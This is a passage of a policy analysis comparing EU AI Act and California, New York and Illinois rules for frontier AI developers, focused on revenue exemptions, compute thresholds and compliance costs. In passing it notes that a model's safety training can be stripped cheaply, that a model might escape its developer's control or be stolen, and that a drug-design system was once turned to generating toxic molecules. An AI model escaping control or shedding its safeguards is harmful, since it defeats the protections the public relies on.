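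The standard rises as the leading models improve, because the Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of capability. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could have been among the leaders in 2024 and be well behind them in 2026. This should help small open-source laboratories whose models trail the leaders. It will not help every small open-source laboratory, because one that trained as efficiently as Anthropic could build a leading model with fewer than 10^26 operations.

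Safeguards do not count in the developer's favour. If a model could help someone build a weapon, the Commission regards the risk as present even if the developer has trained the model to refuse. It treats that training as one way of managing the risk. An open-source licence is not enough for an exemption either.

The systemic-risk duties apply while the Commission considers the developer's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the developer, and an open-source model regains its lighter treatment. The developer must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from when the model met the condition, so a developer cannot delay them by filing a weak case.

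### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model that used fewer than 10^25 operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, with regard to the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The first four, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces, are:

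- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or related measures such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output the model handles

The rest of the annex covers benchmark results, the model's autonomy and access to tools, its reach in the EU market and its number of registered end users. A model is presumed to have a high market impact once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

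The user criteria suit hosted models better than open-weight ones. A company that downloads weights from a public repository usually does not register with the developer, so thousands of European businesses could adopt an open model without triggering the presumption. The Commission would then have to rely on evidence of the model's capabilities or on rougher measures of its reach, such as download counts.

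Designation takes effect when the Commission informs the provider. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after each refusal. The Commission can also designate a model that crossed the threshold of 10^25 operations if its provider failed to report it. In that case, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, and the Commission can fine the provider for failing to report.

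California, New York and Illinois have no comparable way to reach a developer below their compute threshold.

### What a systemic-risk provider must do

The provider of an open systemic-risk model owes everything in the last column of the earlier table. Besides the ordinary duties, the European Commission lists four more:

- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
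- Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level.
- Track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- Protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

These duties last as long as the model does. Any later training by the same provider counts as part of the same model, so the provider cannot make it count as a new model by fine-tuning and renaming it.

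Some of these duties are harder to carry out for open-weight models after release. The provider must keep assessing the model, but it cannot observe incidents or install fixes on other people's computers. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model from the market, but the provider cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. An open-weight provider therefore has to do most of its risk reduction before release.

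### When a company that modifies an open model becomes its provider

An open-source licence lets other companies retrain a model. The Commission considers a company that does so the provider of the modified model, with duties of its own, if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it treats a modification as significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

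A company that fine-tunes an open-source model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations becomes a provider if it uses more than 2 × 10^24 operations, which would cost about $2.8 million on the earlier H100 arithmetic. Fine-tuning with 5 × 10^22 operations, less than 1 percent of the original amount, would not make it a provider. A company that does become a provider needs documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary that cover only the modification. If it releases the modified model as open source, it needs only the copyright policy and the summary.

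If the original model poses systemic risk, the modified model does too, and a company that passes the one-third threshold takes on all the systemic-risk duties. For Developer D's open model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $93 million. Few companies would spend that much on modifying someone else's model. But if a company can neither find out nor estimate the original's compute, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations, which costs about $4.6 million to reach. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore expose companies that build on its model to these duties at a twentieth of the spending.

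Veale and Quintais warn in *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) that the scope of the rules on open-source models and fine-tuning may let companies avoid regulation. The Commission's thresholds leave one such gap. Suppose a laboratory releases an open model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, and another company trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The Commission counts the compute behind inherited weights, so the modified model's total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. But the laboratory never crossed that threshold, and the second company is not a provider under the guide because it used less than a third of the original compute. The same can happen with any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations.

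The Commission could still act in such a case, because the one-third figure is only a guide. This flexibility would also matter if someone removed a model's safety training, which could significantly change the systemic risk but takes far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the one-third figure and says it may revise its approach.

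### What small and mid-sized firms get

The EU defines small and medium-sized enterprises as firms with fewer than 250 employees and either no more than €50 million in turnover or no more than €43 million in assets. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended several of their privileges under the Act to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover. It took effect on July 27, 2026. Lawmakers reasoned that firms that outgrow the first category face similar administrative burdens and should not suddenly have to follow the rules for large companies.

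Small and mid-cap firms may now submit simplified technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and may scale their quality management to their size. If the AI Office sets up an EU-level sandbox, where companies can test new systems under supervision, these firms will also get priority access to it. The Omnibus postponed the main duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

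Nearly all of this concerns AI systems, the products that companies build with models. The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models in Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026), a guide from a trade association for small technology firms, lists relief from the general-purpose model rules among the requests that lawmakers did not grant. A small developer could test a chatbot in the sandbox and still have to meet every duty that applies to the model behind it.

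The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures that companies can sign to demonstrate compliance, offers a little more relief for smaller firms. The Act requires the Code's reporting commitments to reflect differences in size and capacity, so the Code's safety chapter allows small and mid-cap firms to comply in simpler ways and to ask the AI Office for help with independent evaluations. But a smaller signatory must still assess and reduce its model's systemic risks. A company that does not sign must justify its own methods and can expect more requests for information, which is likely to be harder for a start-up without a compliance department.

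The Commission also promised particular consideration for companies that were preparing their first systemic-risk model when the rules began to apply in August 2025. This helped newcomers of any size, but it affected only the Commission's approach to enforcement and left the companies' duties unchanged.

The AI Act's duties for providers of systemic-risk models apply regardless of revenue. A ten-person company that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations has the same statutory duties as Google, unless it persuades the Commission that the model is not among the most advanced. The compute for such a run costs about $28 million on H100s, which a well-funded start-up with no sales could afford.

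### How fines treat small providers

The Act treats small model providers less favourably on fines than small providers of AI systems. For most breaches involving AI systems, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The higher amount applies to large companies, and the lower applies to small firms and, since the Omnibus, to small mid-caps. For breaches of the general-purpose model rules, the higher amount applies to every provider.

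Developer B, with $50 million in revenue, could pay at most $1.5 million for a breach involving a high-risk system if it met the EU's definition of a small or mid-cap firm. For a breach involving its model, it could pay up to €15 million, or about a third of its annual revenue. The Commission, which has had the power to fine model providers since August 2, 2026, has to set fines in proportion to the breach and can reduce them for companies that follow the Code of Practice, so it would be unlikely to impose the maximum fine on a cooperative start-up.

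Providers with turnover of €500 million or less all face the same maximum fine of €15 million, because 3% of their turnover does not exceed that amount. The less a provider earns, the larger this maximum is relative to its turnover. California's civil penalty coincidentally begins to apply at almost the same revenue.

### The four developers under EU and California law

Suppose that all four invented developers offer their models in the EU.

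| Developer | EU duties | Maximum EU fine | California duties | Maximum penalty under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rich, 2 × 10^26 operations, closed | Systemic-risk | About $60 million | Heavier | $1 million per violation |
| B: little revenue, 2 × 10^26, closed | Systemic-risk | €15 million | Lighter | None |
| C: rich, 5 × 10^24, closed | Ordinary | About $60 million | None | None |
| D: little revenue, 2 × 10^26, open weights | Systemic-risk | €15 million | Lighter | None |

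The EU and California differ most in how they treat developers B and D. The EU requires both to evaluate their models and reduce the risks they find, while California does not require this of smaller developers. All three developers above 10^25 operations could contest their EU classification, but at twenty times the threshold they would need strong evidence that their models were less capable than the leading ones.

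A model that B kept inside the company would count as being on the EU market only if B used it for work essential to a product or service for others, or in a way that affected the rights of people in the EU.

C has no duties in California, but in the EU it must keep a technical file, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a training summary. It must also appoint a representative if it is based outside the EU. C could reduce these duties to the copyright policy and the training summary by releasing the model under the standard MIT licence, with the required information and without charging for access.

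D could get the same relief only by training a smaller model or by convincing the Commission that its current one is not among the most advanced. D's revenue does not affect its EU duties, whereas in California, revenue growth from $50 million to $600 million would move D to the heavier tier the following year.

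## The case for lighter duties on small developers

The EU holds small developers of systemic-risk models to the same duties as Google. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois thought this was too demanding, as did Anthropic, whose 2025 proposal supplied California's first revenue figure. Many start-up investors and trade groups also want to protect small developers, although some would prefer no state AI laws.

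Supporters of lighter duties argue that compliance costs a small company nearly as much as it costs a large one, which helps established companies keep out new rivals. They add that officials and auditors can examine only so many models and should start with the biggest developers. They also expect falling training costs to bring smaller and smaller companies above any fixed compute threshold.

### Why compliance weighs more on a small company

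Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* recommended exempting start-ups and very small companies, defined by either revenue or research and development spending. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it supported such exemptions because smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. The first reason does not apply to a company that has already trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The case for lighter duties on Developer B, which has used as much compute as Developer A, therefore rests on the cost of compliance.

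To write a safety framework, a company has to decide which dangerous capabilities to look for, design tests for them and plan its response to an incident. Most of this work is the same whether the company earns $50 million or $2 billion. Other costs grow with the number of models it releases.

Suppose a safety programme needs ten specialists at $400,000 each, plus $1 million of outside testing and auditing for every frontier model. These are invented figures, but they show how the burden changes with size:

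- Developer B has one model, so it pays $5 million, or 10 percent of its $50 million revenue.
- If Developer A has ten models, it pays $14 million, or 0.7 percent of its $2 billion revenue.

A spends almost three times as much on compliance as B, but B spends about fourteen times as large a share of its revenue. The shares would be equal only if compliance costs rose in proportion to revenue.

### What published estimates suggest

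The closest published estimates concern other California rules. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, describes an official assessment of new rules under the state's consumer privacy law. After talking to people in the industry, the state's economists estimated that a company would need 120 hours to complete a risk assessment in the first year. At $56.40 an hour, a simple average of the wages of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, that comes to $6,768 per company.

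The same essay, posted on LessWrong as *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S*, also gives the official range of 240 to 360 hours for California's rules on automated decisions. At the same wage, 360 hours would cost $20,304.

*The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) gives much higher cost estimates for AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions in areas such as hiring. Rinehart used four language models to produce the estimates, which ranged from $2 million to $6 million per company over ten years, or $200,000 to $600,000 a year.

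The table shows each figure as a share of three companies' annual revenue and of a $100 million training run. The last row uses the invented safety programme for a company with one frontier model.

| Cost | Amount | $20 million revenue | $200 million revenue | $2 billion revenue | $100 million training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy risk assessment, first year | $6,768 | 0.03% | 0.003% | 0.0003% | 0.007% |
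| Automated-decision rules, 360 hours | $20,304 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.02% |
| AB 1018, low estimate, per year | $200,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| AB 1018, high estimate, per year | $600,000 | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.6% |
| Invented frontier safety programme, per year | $5 million | 25% | 2.5% | 0.25% | 5% |

None of the published figures covers the cost of a frontier AI framework, an incident report under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, an Illinois audit or compliance with the EU's Code of Practice. The privacy estimate is almost certainly too low for that work, because a researcher who can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon earns far more than $56 an hour. Rinehart's estimate is closer in scale but less reliable, because it relies on the output of four language models for a different kind of law. The two estimates differ by a factor of almost 90 at the upper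 end, so they don't establish how much it costs to comply with a frontier law.

The strength of the cost argument depends on how much a safety programme costs. Tens of thousands of dollars would be a negligible expense even for a company with $20 million in revenue. Several million would be a serious problem for that company, but only a fraction of a percent of revenue for one with $2 billion.

### Can a company that trains a frontier model afford a safety report?

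The main reply to the cost argument is that anyone who can pay for a frontier training run can also pay for a safety report. Senator Wiener made a version of this argument in July 2025, when SB 53 still had no revenue test.

Revenue is a poor guide to what a company like B can afford, because start-ups pay for training with investors' money. If B spent $93 million on its training run, it must have had much more money than its $50 million in sales. Training cost is a better measure, so the next table compares the training costs calculated earlier with two possible compliance bills, the high AB 1018 estimate and the cost of the invented programme.

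| Training run | Cost of run | $600,000 a year | $5 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations, H100 chips | $139 million | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| 10^26, B200 chips | $93 million | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| 10^26, B200 chips, 8-bit arithmetic | $46 million | 1.3% | 11% |
| 10^25, B200 chips | $9.3 million | 6.5% | 54% |
| 10^25, B200 chips, 8-bit arithmetic | $4.6 million | 13% | 109% |

The reply is convincing at the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Even the $5 million programme adds only 4 to 11 percent to the cost of the training run, and the true share would be lower because the company also pays for staff, data and failed experiments. At the EU's threshold of 10^25, the same programme could cost more than the run itself. A European start-up with one model slightly above that threshold therefore has a much stronger case for relief than an American one above 10^26, although the EU gives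 it less relief.

The case for lighter duties also depends on what each duty costs. The seven facts that a smaller developer must publish in California would cost almost nothing to collect. But Illinois's annual audit would require a start-up to pay an outside firm every year, even when it had trained nothing new.

Legislators can also reduce costs without exempting anyone. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, point out that SB 53's final text requires companies to report fewer kinds of incidents than earlier drafts did. They expect this to lower companies' costs but warn that the state will learn less about emerging dangers. A size exemption also means the state learns less, but the only information it loses is from smaller developers.

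### Whether heavy duties protect established companies

Critics of AI regulation often accuse Anthropic of supporting rules that would hold back its competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's lead AI official, accused the company of "regulatory capture", or using regulation for its own commercial benefit. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state rules that was "damaging the startup ecosystem".

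Safety requirements could plausibly burden new companies more than established ones. In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. A company that already has a safety team and a published framework pays little extra when both become compulsory. A newcomer has to build both when its investors would prefer to spend the money on chips and researchers.

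Support from large companies is weak evidence that a law is inexpensive to comply with. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argues that Illinois's SB 315 is not particularly burdensome, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Their endorsements suggest that those two companies can accept an annual audit, but don't show what the audit would cost a laboratory with thirty employees. The article's better reason is that the bill's main duties apply only to the very largest developers.

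Anthropic's support for size exemptions is evidence against Sacks's charge that it is trying to burden start-ups, since a company with that aim would have little reason to propose exempting them. Anthropic might still gain an advantage over a rival that had just crossed $500 million in revenue, but that rival could afford a $5 million safety programme, which would cost 1 percent of its revenue.

Trade groups have opposed these laws even when start-ups are exempt. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, backs the American Innovators Network, which opposed SB 315 together with other technology groups. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the firm joined Meta, OpenAI and Google in warning that state legislation of any kind would burden AI companies. In the year before SB 53 passed, 38 states had enacted more than 100 AI-related laws, most of them on consumer protection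 and bias. Each different law adds the fixed cost of another legal review. That added cost is smaller for frontier duties, because California, New York and Illinois use almost identical definitions and a company can reuse most of one framework in all three states.

Delay could hurt a start-up more than paperwork would. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes Sacks's warning that a federal approval system would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". A start-up that spends $10 million a month and waits three months for permission to release its only model would spend $30 million before making a sale, six times the annual cost of the hypothetical safety programme. An established company can keep selling its older models while it waits.

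None of the three state laws makes a developer wait for approval, so the objection has more force against proposals such as the one Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei had previously favoured transparency laws because he thought stricter rules risked creating "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" while lawmakers knew so little about the dangers. By 2026 he considered those dangers clear enough to justify compulsory outside testing, modelled on aircraft regulation. Heavier duties cost developers more, so it matters more which developers are exempt.

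Fortune's writer replied to Sacks that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though it regulates its sandwich shops closely. The comparison is fair in that regulation does not automatically end competition. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and a single AI company, unlike a restaurant, can serve a whole country, so losing a few challengers would matter more in AI.

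### Limited numbers of officials and auditors

A regulator has to choose how to spend its staff's time. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will be above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. If one analyst needed a month to review a model, reviewing them all once would take 9 to 26 years of work. Anyone with the right skills could also earn more at the companies under review.

Outside auditors were also scarce when California considered SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed delaying the bill's audits until 2030 to give the auditing industry, which it called "nascent," time to grow. If every frontier developer had needed an audit at once, small companies would have had to compete with OpenAI and Google for the few qualified firms.

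A shortage of auditors would normally raise prices, but weak standards could lower them. In October 2026 Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI criticised a federal draft that let evaluators certify themselves. Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Bullock expected auditors to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. Small developers could afford such audits, but they would reveal little about the developers' models.

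Regulators' limited attention is a better reason to inspect selectively than to exempt companies from reporting. Tax authorities examine a small share of returns closely, but they still expect everyone to file one. Requiring incident reports from Developer B would take no official's time until B had an incident, and the state would then have good reason to read the report. The argument from limited attention therefore supports the way the three states divide most of their duties, with reports from every frontier developer and closer scrutiny only of the large ones.

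### Falling training costs

Small developers' best argument may be that falling compute prices could subject them to duties meant for frontier developers. If the price of compute fell by 30 percent a year, the $93 million training run at the American threshold would cost about $16 million after five years. Universities and modest start-ups could then legally count as frontier developers without building anything near the frontier of that time.

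SB 53 also created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster intended partly for start-ups and researchers. If the state built it and charged little for its use, a company without much money might get a large amount of training compute. The main reply's assumption that only a rich company can train a frontier model would then no longer hold.

Cheaper chips may help a start-up cross 10^26 operations, but a revenue test would still spare it the heavier duties if its revenue were $500 million or less. Legislators could also protect the start-up by raising the compute threshold each year, but they would have to act in time and choose the right number, while a revenue test needs no yearly change.

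### Sacks and the Anthropic-drafted federal bill

The argument over falling costs became a public dispute in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), independent evaluators would check laboratories and their models, and the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates attacked the bill as too weak.

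Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. The post, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", is reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On compute alone, this is a fair prediction, because a run of 10²⁵ operations already costs less than $10 million on B200 chips.

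The proposal behind the bill has a second test, however. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals" in the company's Advanced AI Framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That framework, summarised in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would cover a model only if it met both of these conditions:

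- The developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations.
- The company earns more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

Developers B and D would each meet the first condition, but not the second unless they spent over $1 billion on research. Developer A would meet both if more than a quarter of its $2 billion revenue came from AI. Developer C would fall short on compute.

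Anthropic's statement does not show that the draft kept the second condition. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language but left out some things Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduced Cimino's response to critics, which discussed federal preemption, the power to block models and how much harm would justify using it. Sacks was right about start-ups if the draft omitted the size test, which would have protected most of them.

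Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that "it's hard to imagine a startup meeting" a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. WIRED replied that a handful of promising start-ups arguably could, since a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars in capital. Those companies would have more rules to follow, but a $5 million safety programme would cost them at most 1 percent of their revenue, or half a percent of a $1 billion research budget.

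Sacks's warning fits established software companies better. A company with $600 million in AI-related sales could train a specialised version of its product for $10 million and fall under the framework, even if its model was years behind the leading models. As more software includes AI features, more companies will have AI-related revenue.

Raising the compute threshold to 10^26 would exempt such a company, but it would also miss most of the Claude models released in 2026, which used less compute than that, according to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. The size test lets lawmakers keep the threshold low enough to cover efficient leading models without covering every start-up that can afford the compute.

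One drawback of Anthropic's framework is that, unlike the state laws, it gives smaller developers no duties. Stanciuc reported that the draft bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If Congress combined that provision with the framework's size test, B might no longer have to report an incident to anyone. Anthropic has since called the draft's preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

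## The case that size exemptions leave dangerous models uncovered

Critics of the revenue test argue that revenue has nothing to do with the danger these laws address, because whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid depends on what the model can do and how well its developer guards it. *More on SB 53*, a 2025 post in the newsletter Out of Control, says, "A 10^26-FLOP model doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it."

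### Newsom's veto and the law he signed a year later

Governor Newsom made a related argument when he vetoed SB 1047, which combined a compute threshold with a cost test. Newsom (2024) warned in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

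The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis gives an example of a specialised AI system that was dangerous without being a large general-purpose model. In 2022, researchers altered a system for designing drugs to select for toxic molecules instead of against them. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, some of them new and potentially deadlier than known ones. Someone would still have had to make and disperse the chemicals, so the experiment didn't show that the system alone could cause mass casualties.

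SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, would not cover that system either. The law applies only to foundation models, which developers train on broad data and design for a wide range of tasks. A model that only designs molecules falls outside that definition, however much compute its developer uses. SB 53 also keeps the 10^26 threshold and places lighter duties on some companies that SB 1047 would have covered in full. If Developer B had spent $139 million on its training run, SB 1047 would have treated it the same as Developer A.

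Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53 are partly compatible. SB 1047 would have required developers to build in safeguards and withhold unreasonably dangerous models, whereas SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so applying it to a harmless model does less harm. Newsom had also asked for rules that could keep pace with the technology, and SB 53 provides for an annual review. But neither difference resolves his concern about a false sense of security, which applies to any law that omits small dangerous models.

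In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz criticised letting companies develop dangerous systems and then restricting how people use them, on the grounds that nobody could enforce the restrictions. If that is right, the law has to regulate development, and a small company's development work matters as much as a large one's.

### What the legislature acknowledged in SB 53

California's legislators acknowledged in the Act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk "in the future" and may then require more legislation.

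The legislators also found that the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", which does not describe B. They found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported enough to protect the public. They concluded that "frontier developers" should have to report, yet the Act requires risk reporting only from the large ones. Disclosure therefore remains optional for newcomers, which may not do it, while the companies the Act compels mostly did it already.

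### Small companies and small models

The debate often runs together small companies and small models, but California's law misses them for different reasons.

| Case | Why the heavier duties do not apply | Would removing the revenue test help? |
|---|---|---|
| A specialised model, such as one that only designs molecules | It is not a foundation model | No |
| An efficient general-purpose model below 10^26 operations | It is below the compute threshold | No |
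| A general-purpose model above 10^26 from a company with little revenue | The company is below the revenue threshold | Yes |

Newsom's argument concerns the first two cases, so it mainly challenges compute thresholds. Only the third case directly challenges the revenue test.

The distinction also matters for DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that is the best-known example of a small company with a powerful model. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), the first model to exceed 10^26 operations, California's compute threshold, was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. DeepSeek had released R1 a month earlier, so the threshold would have excluded it even if DeepSeek had earned billions.

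### The working group's verdict on company size

The experts Newsom appointed after the veto used DeepSeek as their example when they considered thresholds based on properties of the developer. Bommasani and colleagues called such thresholds "generally undesirable" in the current AI industry for two reasons. First, small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might count as fairly small by some conventional measures, such as headcount. Second, a test of company size could cover huge businesses in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

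The second problem is less serious when a law also has a compute threshold. *More on SB 53* cites an estimate that about 9,100 US companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. But few of them are likely to train a model using more than 10^26 operations when they can license one. A compute threshold does not solve the first problem, because it cannot cover a company that the revenue test has excluded.

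Bommasani and colleagues thought that tests of a model's risks, or evidence of its effects after release, were more promising for safety policy. They also noted that experts do not agree on which tests to trust, which makes this approach harder to put into practice. But they accepted revenue tests in laws meant to encourage start-ups. California wanted both to improve safety and to encourage start-ups, so their advice gave it reasons both for and against a revenue test.

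Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, reached a similar position in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on the group's draft. They preferred to combine compute with capability tests, which track risk more closely than compute does. They also accepted exempting small businesses, or creating lighter tiers in which smaller companies would report some information without performing the same evaluations. California's lower tier resembles the second option, except that its routine report contains nothing about risk.

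### A laboratory with no product

The clearest failure of a revenue test would be a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything. Suppose investors give a new company $3 billion:

- In the first year, it trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, which costs about $465 million on B200 chips. It has no revenue.
- In March of the second year, it releases the model, and by December it has earned $900 million.
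- On January 1 of the third year, it becomes a large frontier developer.

The laboratory would have trained the model and sold it for ten months without having to publish a safety framework or a risk assessment. During those months, the model could have been the most capable in the world. Lawfare says SB 53's heaviest burdens fall on "the most powerful and potentially highest-risk players", but in this case they would fall on rivals with less capable models.

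Andreessen Horowitz's *What Counts as an AI Startup* argues that revenue, unlike compute or training cost, shows when a product has reached the market and people are using it. That is a good reason to base exemptions on revenue for harms that grow with the number of customers, such as bad financial advice.

Low revenue is a weaker reason for an exemption when a law addresses catastrophic risk. SB 53's definition of that risk includes harm from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", and a model can escape its developer's control or be stolen before it has any customers. Revenue also doesn't show how widely people use an open-weight model such as Developer D's, because they can download it for free.

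### Security and competition

Under SB 53, large developers must publish their plans for protecting model weights, but a laboratory with no revenue would not have to. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press in September 2025 that a stolen model probably still has some safeguards, but someone with full control of it can remove them by further training.

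The laboratory might not have to report the theft either. The July 2025 draft required companies to report thefts that could lead to safety risks, but a September amendment limited this to thefts that result in death or injury. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to civilisation, objected that the theft itself should be a "huge red flag" because it makes the later injuries possible. The amendment applies to companies of every size, but the public can at least read how a large developer protects its weights.

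Critics suspect that small companies have weaker security, and the main argument for exempting them, that compliance is disproportionately expensive for them, gives this some support. If a safety programme would take 10 percent of a small company's revenue, the company has a strong financial reason not to set one up voluntarily. But this is only an inference from cost, and a start-up with cautious founders and plenty of capital might guard its model weights better than a large company does.

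Lighter duties for smaller developers could also lead larger ones to test less. Anthropic told the Assembly committee that without SB 53, laboratories might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The same pressure could arise between the two tiers. If a large laboratory spends two months on testing while an exempt rival releases its model immediately, the large laboratory loses sales and has a reason to shorten its testing next time.

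Customers could take advantage of the difference too. *More on SB 53* notes that size thresholds can favour large buyers that outsource regulated work to exempt companies. A retailer with $2 billion in revenue might pay an independent start-up $250 million to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The start-up would have only the lighter duties, and the retailer would have none unless a court decided that it had "initiated the training" by ordering the model.

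Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* reports a concern that companies might organise their business to stay under a threshold. The incentive is probably strongest in Illinois, because its law requires an annual audit.

### Who wants wider coverage and who wants none

Organisations that had opposed stricter AI laws made the most direct criticism of the revenue test in 2025. In September, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet told the Assembly committee that SB 53 "should focus on model risk, not developer size". They complained that the bill did not address "small but malicious models" and imposed significant costs on responsible developers of capable models.

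Industry groups had used almost the same words against SB 1047, which had no revenue test. In a letter published by SIIA (2024), a software trade association, a coalition argued that the bill equated size with risk and so missed "small but malicious models". CCIA (2024) called the bill both too broad and too narrow in another letter. In early 2025, CalChamber said in its *2025 Business Issues Privacy and Cybersecurity Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it would support safety frameworks that "do not regulate the AI systems or models themselves". Extending SB 53 to small developers would have met the groups' stated objection, but probably would not have won the chamber's support.

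Other opponents were more open about wanting less regulation for everyone. BSA, another software trade group, warned that publishing safety plans could give criminals a roadmap, an objection that applies to companies of any size. *More on SB 53* calls the revenue exemption illogical on the bill's own terms but concludes that the bill's costs outweigh its benefits for all companies. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill*, citing Politico, reported that legislators had reduced the requirements for companies with revenue below $500 million partly at the technology industry's request. Some of the criticism of the exemption therefore came from the same industry that had asked for it.

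These motives don't make the argument wrong. People who supported regulation also wanted the law to cover more. Tsalidis preferred New York's bill as it stood in September 2025, when it required developers to report thefts before anyone was hurt.

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, proposed in August 2026 that Congress have a federal AI standards centre define covered models by their dangerous capabilities and update the definition regularly. This would cover some efficient models that compute thresholds miss. It would also exempt harmless models, for which the think tank considers current rules a "compliance tax".

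### What the lower tier and future laws can fix

Supporters of the exemption can reply that smaller frontier developers still have to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which answers the charge that the state would know nothing about them. The whistleblower rules also cover some models below the compute threshold, because they refer to foundation models in general. If B also built a smaller model, B's safety staff could report a catastrophic danger from it and be protected from retaliation.

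The reply does not address prevention, because the lower tier does not require B to look for dangerous capabilities before release. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so B could hire outside testers who would be unprotected. A company that has never trained a frontier model, such as the maker of a specialised chemistry system, does not have to report incidents.

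Legislatures can also extend the law later, as California's anticipated in its findings. If the Department of Technology recommended defining frontier models by capability, the law might come to cover efficient models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But the department has to keep the upper tier for well-resourced developers, so its advice is less likely to help with a dangerous model from a company with little money.

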